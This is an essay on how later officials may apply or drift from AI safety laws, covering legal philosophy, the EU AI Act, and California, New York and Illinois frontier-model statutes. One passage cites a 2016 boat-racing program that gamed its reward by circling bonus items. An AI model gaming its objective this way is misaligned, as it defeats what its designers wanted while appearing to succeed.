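# Will later officials apply AI safety rules as intended? Discretion, proportionality and institutional design over decades

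## Letter, purpose and discretion: the problem of later officials

An AI safety law places duties on the companies that build or sell AI systems, and public officials enforce those duties. The law may stay in force for decades, and most of the officials who apply it will have had no part in writing it. They may serve governments that do not share its aims, and they will face technology that its drafters did not foresee. How much of the law's purpose survives depends heavily on their discretion, meaning the range of decisions an official may lawfully make under the same text. The problem is much older than AI, and American telecommunications law provides an unusually clear example.

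In 1996 Congress amended the Communications Act of 1934 to distinguish two kinds of service. A "telecommunications service" carries a user's information from one point to another without changing it. A company that sells one is a common carrier, and must charge just and reasonable rates and let other carriers connect to its network. An "information service" offers the capability to store, retrieve or process information, and the Act regulates it lightly. Neither definition mentions broadband. For almost twenty years the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which applies the Act, treated internet access as an information service. In 2015, under President Obama, it decided that broadband companies sold a telecommunications service, and it imposed net-neutrality rules, which stop providers from blocking or slowing particular websites. In 2018, under President Trump, it classified broadband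 as an information service again. In 2024, under President Biden, it returned to its 2015 view, though the definitions had not changed. Judge Griffin recounts this history in *In re MCP No. 185* (2025), in which the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, set aside the 2024 order and held that broadband is an information service.

The Republican-led commission argued that lighter regulation would foster innovation and investment, the Washington Examiner reported. EPIC, a privacy group, backed the 2024 rules because it expected them to make providers answerable for the privacy and security of their customers' data (*Sixth Circuit Rejects FCC Authority Over ISPs*, 2025). For most of this period, both readings were lawful. Under the Chevron doctrine, courts accepted any permissible reading of an unclear statute by the agency in charge of it, and the appeals court in Washington upheld both the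 2015 and 2018 orders. Judges began to look for the single best reading only after the Supreme Court overruled Chevron in 2024. The FCC also had discretion over which duties to apply. In its 2024 order, it classed broadband companies as common carriers, then used its power of forbearance to exempt them from most of a common carrier's duties, including rate regulation.

These swings can be overstated. At an earlier stage of the case, Chief Judge Sutton counted only three years out of twenty-eight in which the stricter reading was in force.

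### What the words cover and what the rule is for

Legal philosophers discuss this problem through a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park, an example that experimenters have since tested on real readers. The Oxford philosopher H.L.A. Hart (1958) used it in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* to describe how general words work. A car is plainly a vehicle, but bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes may or may not be. Hart argued that such words have a core of settled meaning surrounded by a "penumbra" of debatable cases, where logic alone gives no answer. Somebody has to decide, with some idea of what the law ought to be, and take responsibility for the decision. Hart also noted that human invention keeps producing new cases of this sort. That point is especially relevant to a law about a fast-moving technology.

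Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher, replied the same year that even the core is less secure than it looks. He took Hart to be saying that interpretation consists mostly of fixing the meaning of single words. His counterexample was a group of patriots who want to mount a military truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is plainly a vehicle, but Fuller thought that nobody could tell whether the rule covered it without asking what the rule was for. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) examines the example at length.

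The letter of a rule is what its words literally cover, and its purpose, or spirit, is what the legislature enacted it to achieve. Purposive interpretation means reading the words in light of that purpose.

The letter of a rule can diverge from its purpose because rules generalise. *Rules and the Rule of Law* (Schauer, 1991) treats a rule as a generalisation that officials follow even where it fits its own justification badly. A minimum driving age of sixteen, for example, is an imperfect proxy for responsible driving. A rule is over-inclusive where it catches cases outside its purpose, and under-inclusive where it misses cases within it. In Schauer's example, a police officer may ticket those, and only those, who drive faster than 55 miles per hour. She will ticket a careful driver doing 60 on an empty road and let a reckless one go by at 50 in fog. If she were told instead to "ensure safe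 driving", she could avoid both mistakes, but the result would depend on her idea of what is safe.

Schauer still thinks that officials should often follow the rule, partly because an official who may set it aside whenever the result looks silly will sometimes misjudge what is silly. If following the rule produces six mistakes in a thousand decisions and free judgement produces ten, following the rule is better, even though each of the six looks easy to correct on its own. Another reason is the division of power. Even if a police officer had good reason to think that a forbidden wiretap would do more good than harm, and was right, Schauer, like many people, would be reluctant to give him the authority to add an exception to the rule.

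For Schauer, whether a rule should prevail depends on the institution, the country, the era, and the mistakes that officials are likely to make. He describes American law as a compromise in which rules have presumptive force and officials depart from them only when a strong reason to do so is hard to miss. Officials therefore correct gross misfits but let small ones stand. Schauer's advice to consider officials' likely mistakes is sound but hard to follow for a law that has to last for decades, because its drafters would have to estimate the judgement of officials not yet appointed.

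### Rules and standards

Lawyers call "speed limit 55" a rule and "ensure safe driving" a standard. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992), an economic analysis, distinguishes the two by timing. Lawmakers set a rule's content before people act, whereas whoever judges the conduct sets a standard's content afterwards. Rules therefore take more work to write, but standards take more work to use, since each person must guess what the standard will demand and each adjudicator must work it out afresh. People can find out more easily what a rule requires, so they are more likely to follow it. Kaplow treats a law's level of detail as a separate question, because a long statute may leave its main terms to be decided later and a short one may settle everything in advance.

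Kaplow's concern is cost, but his distinction between rules and standards also bears on who ends up making the law. If a statute is thirty years old, its standards are filled in by today's officials, with their own knowledge and sympathies, while its rules still reflect those of the drafters. Later officials keep some discretion even under a rule, because at the edge of its words, in Hart's penumbra, a rule works much like a standard. The two definitions that Congress wrote in 1996 read like rules, but when applied to broadband they left the commission about as much room as "ensure safe driving" leaves the officer.

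### Three ways to lose a purpose

The enacting coalition is the group of legislators and allies whose agreement passed the law. The coalition's purpose can fail for three different reasons, and the park example illustrates all three. Suppose a town council banned vehicles so that children could play safely.

- The park keepers may have aims of their own. Keepers who dislike arguments wave delivery vans through, and keepers who like quiet chase off every tricycle. This is bureaucratic drift: a departure from the coalition's aims because the agency's own aims differ.
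- A new council may take office with the support of motorists, and either lean on the keepers or amend the by-law. This is coalitional drift: later politicians with other aims steer the agency or change the law.
- Everyone may stay loyal to the children while heavy delivery drones come into use, which are dangerous and not obviously vehicles. This is governance misspecification: the proxy in the rule, here the word "vehicle", no longer tracks the purpose.

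The remedies differ, and they can work against each other. Protecting the keepers from the new council also frees them to follow their own tastes, a trade-off that political scientists have modelled formally. It can also be hard to tell whether drift has occurred. The FCC's reversals followed presidential elections, which looks like coalitional drift, but calling any one of them drift requires knowing what the Congress of 1996 wanted for a service like broadband, and the commissions and the judges disagreed about that.

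### When the proxy fails

The term "governance misspecification" comes from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research organisation. Its article *The Governance Misspecification Problem* borrows the idea from AI research, where engineers often train a system on a measurable proxy, or stand-in, for what they want. In 2016, for example, OpenAI researchers rewarded a program for points in a boat-racing game, assuming that points would come from finishing the course. The program scored higher by driving in circles through the same bonus items. Legislators do something similar when they write a proxy into law. The article's fuller definition also covers how officials interpret and enforce the rule, so it overlaps somewhat with drift, but its historical cases mostly concern the proxy itself.

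One of these is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to place nuclear weapons "in orbit around the Earth". It soon became clear that the Soviet Union planned to exploit a gap in this wording. Its system sent a missile into an orbital trajectory and brought it down on its target before it had completed a circuit. On the article's reading, an object is in orbit only after it has completed at least one circuit, so the system complied with the treaty. A strike by this route could also evade the American early-warning radars of the time. The United States responded mainly by improving its warning systems. In 1979 the two sides agreed on an arms treaty that named "fractional orbital missiles", but it never entered into force.

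The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 failed more completely. Record companies and makers of recording equipment had argued for years over whether people could lawfully copy music at home. Congress settled the matter by permitting home copying and adding a royalty to the price of digital recording equipment. It expected digital audio tape recorders to become common in American homes and regulated them in great detail. But the Act's definition of a "digital musical recording" left out anything stored on a computer hard drive, and the Rio, an early MP3 player, took its music from hard drives. When the record industry sued, the Ninth Circuit, another federal appeals court, held that the Act did not cover the device. The judges noted that this would "effectively eviscerate the Act" but followed its plain words. The royalty scheme became irrelevant even though the judges had applied the text faithfully.

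A numerical proxy can fail repeatedly. In the 1990s the American government restricted exports of "supercomputers" to keep them from countries that might use them to design missiles and nuclear weapons, and it defined them by millions of theoretical operations per second. The threshold was 195 in 1991. As ordinary computers grew faster, officials raised it to 1,500 in 1994, 7,000 in 1996 and 12,300 in 1999, then three times in 2000, ending at 85,000, more than four hundred times the original figure. Each time, the old threshold had come to cover machines that foreign firms already sold freely. Meanwhile engineers learned to link cheap computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, so the controls also failed to serve their purpose. They stayed in force until 2006. The compute thresholds in current AI laws, which count the operations used to train a model, are proxies of the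 same kind.

Later officials can be too strict as well as too lax, as the supercomputer line was, though discussion of safety laws tends to focus on laxity. The American computer-crime statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes access to a computer "without authorization". Read literally, it makes it a crime to break a website's terms of service or look at social media on a work computer against company policy. None of its drafters or supporters wanted that, according to the LawAI article, but prosecutors brought such cases before the courts narrowed the terms. Nevada's 2011 law on driverless cars defined them so broadly that it covered ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance, and the legislature had to repeal it and start again.

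People do not judge the two errors alike. To Schauer, an official who lets a guide dog into a restaurant despite a "no dogs" sign seems to claim little authority, while one who stretches the sign to exclude bears and pigs seems to claim a lot. He warns that this impression rests on a prior view about which misuse of official power is worse. Under a safety law, waiving a rule may be more dangerous than extending it, even though it looks more modest. One error may also be harder to correct than the other. Crootof and Ard (2021), in *Structuring Techlaw*, point out that the choice between a permissive and a precautionary starting position affects whether the burden of getting rules made falls on those who profit from a technology or those it harms. The size, concentration and political power of each group then affect whether early mistakes are corrected. If so, strictness that hurts a few well-organised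 companies should attract complaints sooner than laxity that puts a scattered public at slightly greater risk.

To guard against failing proxies, the LawAI article recommends using fewer of them, stating the purpose in the text, reviewing rules on a schedule and letting agencies update rules quickly. It acknowledges that there is little evidence on whether purpose clauses work, and that agencies often treat reviews as box-ticking. Its example of a quick update is the Commerce Department's control of AI chips. In October 2022 the department restricted sales of advanced chips to China, and Nvidia redesigned its products to fall just inside the limits. In October 2023 the department banned the redesigned chips under a rule that took effect within a week. The department used its power to serve the rule's purpose, but an agency that had stopped caring about that purpose could loosen the limits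 just as quickly. The flexibility that helps a law keep up with technology therefore also makes it vulnerable to changes of government. Most of the design problems in this field involve that trade-off.

### Whose intention?

All three kinds of departure assume that the law had a purpose, but that purpose is often hard to identify. The ban on vehicles in the park might serve safety, clean air or quiet. According to the LawAI article, its purpose is probably some weighted mixture that nobody wrote down.

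Part of the difficulty is that the members of a legislature may not share a single intention. Hart, arguing against the theory that law is the command of a sovereign, pointed out that a legislature's membership changes, unlike a long-lived monarch whom people habitually obey. What its members do becomes law because they follow accepted procedures. A majority can therefore pass a statute while its members hope for different things from it, and they may have had no view on the question that later matters most. Schauer, writing on Fuller's truck, separates the purpose that a reasonable person would see in a law from the mental states of the people who drafted it. An interpreter can look for that purpose even where the drafters' intentions are missing or contradictory. But reasonable people in different decades may see different purposes in the same words, and Crootof and Ard list "evolving aims",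 alongside under- and over-inclusion, among the reasons a law may no longer achieve its purpose.

How broadly one states a rule's purpose also matters. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 banned any "technology, product, service, device" designed mainly to break the encryption on copyrighted works. Howard Coble, one of its architects, said that its drafters had aimed it at "black boxes", physical gadgets for piracy. No such gadgets appeared, because pirates used free software instead, and courts applied the ban to that software and even to hyperlinks to it. LawAI considers the rule over-inclusive because Congress had not meant to restrict the publication of computer code. But if the purpose was to stop piracy, one could reply that the broad wording served it fairly well. Schauer asks whether an official who may set aside a rule's words for its purpose may also set aside that purpose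 for a deeper one. Without a limit, purposive interpretation gradually becomes doing whatever seems best.

The problem is worse when a statute is a compromise between competing aims. The Audio Home Recording Act gave consumers the freedom to copy and record companies a royalty. The record companies could call the Rio music player an evasion of the Act, and its owners could say they were doing what the Act was meant to protect. The Communications Act imposes heavy duties on common carriers but also declares that the internet has flourished under "a minimum of government regulation", and the Sixth Circuit opened its opinion with that declaration. A purpose clause in an AI law that named both safety and innovation would likewise let later officials emphasize either one and cite the text in support.

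In many cases, a law's purpose is still a useful standard for judging how officials apply it. Hardly anyone would argue that the parties to the 1967 treaty meant to permit a nuclear strike through space as long as the missile came down before completing an orbit. Where the law records a bargain, later officials should be judged against the whole bargain. An official who enforces only half of it has departed from the law, even if a purpose clause names that half.

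## What current AI safety laws leave for later officials to decide

The main laws on the safety of advanced AI identify the most capable models largely by the amount of computation used to train them, and place duties on the companies that develop those models. The laws differ in who can change which parts without a new statute. In the European Union, the executive can change the computation threshold. In California, New York and Illinois, only the legislature can change it, but the companies write much of the content of their own duties.

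### The European Union

The EU AI Act of 2024 puts extra safety duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", its category for the most capable models. Under Article 51, a model falls into this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because these are hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of computer arithmetic. A provider whose model exceeds this threshold must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks.

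The Commission can depart from the threshold in either direction. A provider whose model exceeds it may argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. An annex lists the criteria, which include the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of users. The annex does not weight these criteria, so two Commissions could both read it correctly and still reach opposite decisions about the same model.

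Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall" amend the thresholds "when necessary" for them to reflect the state of the art, but the Commission judges when an amendment is necessary. It makes these amendments by delegated act, a legal measure that it adopts itself under a power granted in the statute, and it can revise the annex in the same way. The European Parliament and the Council of member governments, which together passed the Act, have three months to object to a delegated act and can extend that by another three. Either may also revoke the power. The delegation runs for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless one of them opposes renewal.

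These checks guard against the Commission overusing its power, but they do little if it fails to act. If the Commission leaves an outdated threshold in place, the Parliament and the Council cannot write a delegated act themselves. They would need new legislation, which the Commission normally has to propose.

Article 51(3) also lacks an anti-backsliding clause, a provision that lets officials tighten a standard but not loosen it. The Act has a similar safeguard elsewhere, which allows the Commission to remove a use from the list of high-risk AI systems only if the overall level of protection does not fall. That condition does not apply to the compute threshold. Whether raising the threshold would be faithful to the Act depends on the Act's purpose. If the purpose is to monitor the most capable models, raising the threshold as models grow is consistent with it, and the definition of high-impact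 capabilities favours this reading. But if the purpose is to prevent serious harm, a model that could help someone build a weapon does not become safer because a newer model is more capable. The definition of systemic risk favours this second reading because it refers to effects on public health, safety and fundamental rights.

Article 55 requires providers to evaluate their models with protocols "reflecting the state of the art", assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents "without undue delay", and maintain an "adequate" level of cybersecurity. In Kaplow's terms these duties are standards, with almost all of their content decided later. The article does not specify how much risk may remain after mitigation. Until the European standards bodies publish technical standards, a provider can show compliance by following the voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025. A provider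 that does not follow the Code must show that its own methods are adequate, and the Commission assesses them. The Commission supervises these models through its AI Office and may fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Under Article 112, the Commission must check the lists of prohibited practices and high-risk uses every year, evaluate the AI Office's powers by August 2028, and report on the whole Act by August 2029 and every four years after that, with proposed amendments if necessary. The Commission is thus reviewing a system it largely runs. The legislature can also change the Act at any time, as it did when it postponed the duties for high-risk systems.

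### Three American states

The California Legislature's *SB 53* has been in force since January 2026. New York's governor signed a bill amending the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026), and the amended Act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. All three laws use the same core template, according to a law firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A "frontier model" is a general-purpose model trained on broad data using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. A "large frontier developer" is a company that trains such models and, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Most of the duties fall on large developers.

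Agencies in the three states cannot change those two numbers. They can only recommend changes to the legislature. California's Department of Technology must do so every year from 2027, New York's new AI office from 2028, and Illinois' emergency management agency from 2029. California's instruction is the most detailed. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the department to consider whether "frontier model" still covers models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development" and whether "large frontier developer" still covers well-resourced developers. The yearly reports in New York and Illinois need only contain any "recommended updates".

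Fixed numbers still leave room for interpretation. The count of operations includes the original training run and any later training that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". Suppose a company takes another firm's finished frontier model and adds a little training of its own. In the Assembly's version of the amending bill, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bases its definition of a frontier developer on computing power that the person itself "has used, or intends to use", so this company seems to fall outside the law. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lacks those words, so an Illinois official could argue either that it covers such companies or that it doesn't.

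New York delegates the most. Its office in the Department of Financial Services may adopt rules to implement the law "as needed". It may also consider further reporting or publication duties if it determines that they would promote safety and transparency "consistent with the underlying purpose" of the law. This writes purposive interpretation into the statute, and the officials who use the power decide what the purpose supports. The legislature's findings give them some guidance by describing an intent "to create more transparency", which would support a demand for more documents much better than a ban on releasing a model.

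Illinois and New York also leave officials to decide when following federal rules can count as complying with state law. The Illinois agency must designate federal laws, regulations or guidance documents that are "substantially equivalent" to the state's own requirements, including its audit requirement. A developer that chooses to follow a designated document is treated as complying with the Illinois Act to the extent that it meets the federal terms. New York has a similar provision, but it covers only the reporting of safety incidents. A later agency could relax the Illinois law considerably by accepting a weak federal document as substantially equivalent, though it would have to defend the choice against the listed conditions for designation. If a federal document stops meeting the conditions, New York's office must revoke the designation, while the Illinois agency must issue updated guidance.

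### What the developers decide

The state laws leave more discretion to the companies than to anyone else. Each large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document on how it manages catastrophic risk. The statutes define that risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. But the developer sets the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous, chooses the safeguards, and decides which changes to a model are large enough to need a new public report. It may also rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. New York requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each topic, while Illinois requires it to describe how the company "approaches"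 each one, and a strict official could read these as different requirements.

None of the three laws sets a minimum level of safety that a framework must reach. A company faces a civil penalty for breaking its own framework, so it can reduce its risk of a penalty by promising less. An official who thought a framework was far too weak could argue that it failed to address a required topic, or that the company had misled the public about its risks, but would struggle to penalise the company for the weakness alone.

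Unlike California and New York, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year from 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the result. The auditor must report whether the company has "substantially complied" and assess its internal controls. Since compliance includes following the company's own framework, the auditor should catch failures to follow it, but need not judge whether the framework was good enough.

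In all three states, an elected attorney general enforces the law. An attorney general who loses interest can stop enforcing it without any change to its text, and in Illinois and New York private parties, including injured people, cannot sue under it instead. Those two states cap the penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A first fine is therefore at most 0.2% of the annual revenue that makes a company "large", while the European ceiling rises with the company's turnover.

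The table sets out how the four laws divide these decisions.

| Law | Fixed until the legislature acts | Officials may decide | Officials may only recommend | Left to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The list of duties in Article 55; the ceiling on fines | The compute threshold; the criteria for designation; which models below the threshold to designate; whether a provider's methods are adequate | Changes to the duties themselves | Methods of evaluation and mitigation, subject to the Commission's assessment |
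| California, SB 53 | The 10^26 and $500 million definitions | Whether to bring a case | New definitions, every year from 2027 | Risk thresholds and safeguards in its framework |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same two numbers | Implementing rules; further reporting duties; federal equivalents for incident reports; whether to bring a case | Updates to the law, from 2028 | The same, described "in detail" |
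| Illinois, SB 315 | The same two numbers; the yearly audit | Federal equivalents for the Act's requirements; whether to bring a case | Updates to the law, from 2029 | The same, and the choice of auditor |

Bureaucratic drift is a more obvious danger in the EU, where the European Commission sets the threshold, judges adequacy and imposes the fines. American state laws leave officials less to decide, so the more likely failures there are that nobody updates the threshold or that the attorney general does not sue.

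### How specific, and who specifies

Drafters could have divided these decisions differently. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) offers a framework for this, placing requirements on a spectrum from high-level principles, such as a duty to make frontier systems "safe and secure", to specific rules, such as a duty to test for dangerous capabilities under a named protocol. The trade-off is much like Kaplow's between standards and rules. The paper adds that rules quickly become outdated and encourage box-ticking, while principles suit cases where the regulator does not yet know which behaviour would serve the goal.

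The framework separates two questions about each requirement: how specific it should be at most, and who should specify it. The second matters because in practice someone fills in the details of a vague statute, whether a legislature, a regulator, an outside body or the company itself. The chapter applies both questions to nine safety practices, including model evaluations, security for model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), incident and vulnerability reporting, and audits of training data. The answers can differ between practices and change over time.

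For the present, Schuett and colleagues recommend that policymakers mostly mandate principles, have regulators and third parties closely oversee how developers comply, and urgently build up the regulators' capacity. They expect the approach to become more rule-based as knowledge improves. The advice rests on seven stated assumptions:

- The risks are poorly understood and change fast.
- Many safety practices are still immature.
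- Developers are best placed to improve those practices.
- Developers' incentives do not match the public interest.
- Regulators have limited expertise and information.
- Regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules.
- Developers can cope with regulatory uncertainty.

If these assumptions fail, they add, a more rules-heavy approach might be preferable.

The American states adopted the first recommendation and only part of the second. They let developers fill in the principles, as the chapter advises, but gave officials little power to judge whether the result is adequate, even though the chapter treats such judgment as the regulator's comparative strength. The fourth assumption makes that omission serious, because if companies' incentives diverge from the public's, somebody outside the company has to be able to reject a weak framework. The EU followed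 the advice more closely, since the Commission can judge a provider's methods and the Code of Practice adds detail to Article 55.

The planned move from principles to rules also affects drift. Principles give officials the most discretion in the early years, when the people who passed the law are still around to object. If rules then replace the principles, later officials inherit something firmer. If they don't, officials thirty years on will be applying phrases like "state of the art" without remembering what they originally meant. In Brussels the regulator and the standards bodies can make the change, but in California and Illinois it mostly needs a new statute, and hence a new coalition. Moving to rules also has a drawback, because rules written in the 2030s would reflect the views of officials at that time rather than those of the enacting coalition.

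### One bill, two readings

Before SB 53, California's legislature passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. In spring 2024, the AI policy writers Dean Ball and Zvi Mowshowitz had read the same draft of the bill and reached nearly opposite conclusions.

The draft applied to models trained on more than 10^26 operations, and to models that performed as well as one trained with that much computation in 2024. A developer could claim a "limited duty exemption" by certifying, under penalty of perjury, that its model would be no more capable than an existing model that was outside the bill or already exempt. Without the exemption, the developer had to secure the model, be able to shut it down during training, write a safety protocol and follow "covered guidance" from official bodies.

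Ball called the bill an effort to strangle AI. He thought its exemption applied the precautionary principle, and he expected the bill to outlaw open models, whose weights anyone can download. Mowshowitz replied that the exemption was an optional way out of the bill's duties. A developer without one could still train its model behind safeguards and demonstrate safety afterwards. By his count, the bill would have covered no open model then available, and most future ones would also fall outside it. Critics also feared that an official could add up scattered harms, such as medical errors or phishing emails, to reach the bill's $500 million damage threshold. Mowshowitz thought the text plainly excluded this, because it referred to attacks on critical infrastructure, autonomous crimes and threats of similar severity, but he still proposed an amendment to remove any doubt.

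Several of his own worries were that the bill was too weak. It put no limit on how much further training a "derivative" model could receive, so a company could take another developer's open model, train it far beyond the original, and leave the first developer responsible. He suggested treating the result as a new model once the added training passed 25% of the original computation or 10^26 operations, whichever was lower. He noted that only the attorney general could sue, that damages were fairly limited, and that good faith was a defence, so the state might rarely win. Prosecutors almost never charge anyone with perjury over official forms. The law might even protect developers by spelling out how little they had to do. He also accepted that later officials might expand the requirements unwisely or be captured by the industry.

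Part of this dispute was about the text, and Mowshowitz seems to have been right that a developer could lawfully train a covered model without the exemption. The rest was a forecast about officials. Mowshowitz expected the covered guidance to build on existing federal standards and industry practice, and he thought a sensible, flexible regulator could work around the drafting flaws, though he wanted them fixed first. A reader who expects zealous regulators will think the same clause gives them unlimited discretion. The bill's text could not settle which officials California would have in 2040, and both kinds would probably administer a law that lasted that long. The derivative-model gap would have hampered even a diligent official, so drafters can fix that sort of flaw without agreeing on which officials to trust.

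### Keeping definitions current

In his veto message, which a California Legislature analysis of SB 53 quotes, Newsom wrote that any framework for AI "needs to keep pace with the technology itself". He then convened a working group, which published a draft report in March 2025. LawAI staff commented on the draft under their own names. In *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025) call updating "perhaps the most important element of an AI policy". They expect a law that isn't updated to stop covering its intended targets by default. A compute threshold can become over-inclusive, under-inclusive or both. It becomes over-inclusive if experience shows that large models of a certain size are harmless, and under-inclusive if developers get more from less training through better algorithms, through distillation (training a small model on a larger one's outputs), or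 by spending more computation when the model runs.

The comments identify three obstacles. Companies fear sudden changes, legislators fear that an agency will stretch its powers, and state agencies may lack the knowledge to update the rules well. Weil and colleagues address the fear of sudden changes by proposing reviews at predictable intervals, with set procedures, notice and a chance to comment. They address the lack of knowledge by asking that the law name a competent body to update the rules and give it data, outside experts and enough staff to act between reviews when necessary.

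They address the fear of overreach with a purpose clause that limits future updates. One example would confine the law to models that are the most advanced to date in at least one domain, or that "materially and substantially increase the risk" of a named harm. This handles the ambiguity in the European Act rather well, because a dangerous model can stay covered after more advanced models appear. Another example would tell the regulator to aim to exclude models that it "confidently believes" pose little or no material risk. That clause restrains a zealous regulator, but a complacent one may form such beliefs very easily, and the clause would then support its decision to drop models that the legislature meant to cover.

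The comments also propose ways to rely less on the threshold. They suggest using compute as a first filter and adding tests of what a model can do, which track risk more closely but are harder to define and measure. A law can also exempt small businesses, impose lighter duties on some developers, or lift certain duties on a model that has been in use for months without contributing to the relevant risk. For open-source models, the comments propose a general exemption that officials could narrow only if they showed that such models materially increase a specific risk and that milder measures would not suffice. Each of these provisions gives later officials another decision to make, though a narrower one than whether to redraw the whole law.

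California took up part of this advice. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general update the definition of a "large developer" by regulation, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. A later analysis by the same committee lists the concessions the bill's supporters made to address opposition. They replaced that power with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology, dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The state kept a scheduled review by a named agency, but that agency can only recommend changes. In Illinois, a separate bill of the same name, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026), would have had the state's technology department recommend updates. The enacted law gives that task to the emergency management agency, which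 may have less of the expertise that LawAI's staff had in mind.

Letting only the legislature change the compute threshold protects it from a hostile agency, but also makes it harder to update. If the old supercomputer threshold had been set by statute, each of its six increases would have needed an amendment. Even if the number stays the same, its effect will change, because more models will cross 10^26 operations as computing gets cheaper. The revenue test will exempt smaller companies from most of the duties, but the definition does not cover dangerous models trained with less computation.

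The criteria for California's yearly recommendations may reinforce the problem. The department must favour definitions that are simple, that a developer can apply before training begins, and that outsiders can verify. Compute does well on all three criteria, whereas tests of a model's capabilities do badly, especially on the first, because they cannot be run before the model exists. LawAI's staff had asked for further criteria, including how closely a definition tracks risk and how easily a company can evade it, but the statute lists neither. The department must also align its recommendations with any federal definition, as far as that is consistent with the purposes of SB 53. A future Congress or federal agency could therefore shape the recommendations, and California's officials would have to decide how much of the federal definition those purposes allow them to accept.

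## Proportionality clauses and how they can be read

A proportionality clause ties the burden of a duty or sanction to the size of the risk or breach. Drafters include such clauses to stop officials from demanding elaborate precautions against small dangers. But an official has to estimate the danger before applying the clause, and two honest officials may estimate it very differently.

### The test in European law

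In the EU, proportionality is a general principle of law that binds public authorities even where a statute does not mention it. Its usual structure comes from Germany, where courts have applied a three-step test since a 1958 constitutional judgment about pharmacies, according to Galetta (2021). Suppose an official orders an AI company to pay for an outside evaluation of whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon. The order is suitable if the evaluation can detect that ability. It is necessary if no measure that burdens the company less, such as an evaluation it already runs, would work as well. It is proportionate in the strict sense if the burden is not excessive relative to the aim.

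The Court of Justice (1990), the EU's highest court, stated all three requirements in *Fedesa*, a case about a ban on hormones in livestock farming. *Principle of Proportionality*, an entry in the Max Planck Encyclopedia of European Private Law, quotes a judgment from a year earlier in which the Court used almost the same words about charges on businesses. In practice, the Court often leaves out the third requirement unless someone argues it.

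The Court also reviews some measures more strictly than others. It usually asks only whether the EU's own acts are manifestly disproportionate, but asks whether national acts could have been less restrictive, as *Proportionality in EU Law* (2017) explains. The standard also differs between policy choices, penalties and fundamental rights, according to Čičak's *The Principle of Proportionality and the Billerud Ruling* (2017).

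Proportionality has three uses in AI law. It requires more of providers whose models are more dangerous, spares small firms some paperwork because they have less capacity to handle it, and matches fines to the gravity of the breach. These uses depend on different facts, and an official who confuses them can make serious mistakes. A company with forty employees may train a dangerous model, so its size is a reason to simplify its reports but not to accept more danger from its model.

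### The Code's recitals

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, begin the Safety and Security chapter with ten recitals, which are statements of principle that guide how people read the commitments after them. Four of them bear directly on proportionality:

- Recital (c), on proportionality, ties the degree of scrutiny, and especially the detail of documentation and reporting, to the size of the systemic risks. Companies need not repeat assessments that are still appropriate.
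- Recital (g), on precaution, concerns risks for which the scientific data are missing or too poor for a complete assessment. Companies should extrapolate current trends in adoption and development when they identify risks.
- Recital (h) allows simpler compliance for small and medium-sized firms, which may include exemptions from some reporting.
- Recital (i) calls for purposive interpretation of every measure, in light of the objective of assessing and mitigating systemic risks. It also requires readers to interpret the chapter "in conjunction and in accordance with any AI Office guidance".

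Suppose a company assessed a model six months ago and has since connected it to new software tools. Hardly any data exist on whether the tools make the model more useful to someone building a biological weapon. An official could use this lack of data to justify either lightening or extending the company's duties. To lighten them, the official could cite recital (c) and argue that the old assessment is still appropriate, and need not be repeated, because nothing shows that the risk has grown. To extend them, the official could cite recital (g), because missing data are a reason for precaution, and recital (i), because the chapter's purpose is to have such risks assessed.

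The chapter's detailed measures narrow this choice but leave some of it open. For example, access to additional tools calls for an updated report, but only if the model's capabilities or related characteristics have changed "materially". A strict reader of recital (g) could also object that its only concrete instruction is to identify risks, and that it does not add to the duties that follow.

The chapter repeatedly uses the word "appropriate", which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. Those are the first two steps of the European test without the third, so an official could argue that cost is irrelevant once a measure is necessary. Recital (c) does not mention cost either, since it compares scrutiny with risk. A company could answer that the general principle still binds the Commission, including the requirement that burdens not be excessive.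 The ambiguity dates from the first draft. In DigiCon's *European Artificial Intelligence Office published first Draft*, the legal scholar Sümeyye Elif Biber described that draft's proportionality principle as tests of suitability and necessity, and thought that both left significant room for interpretation.

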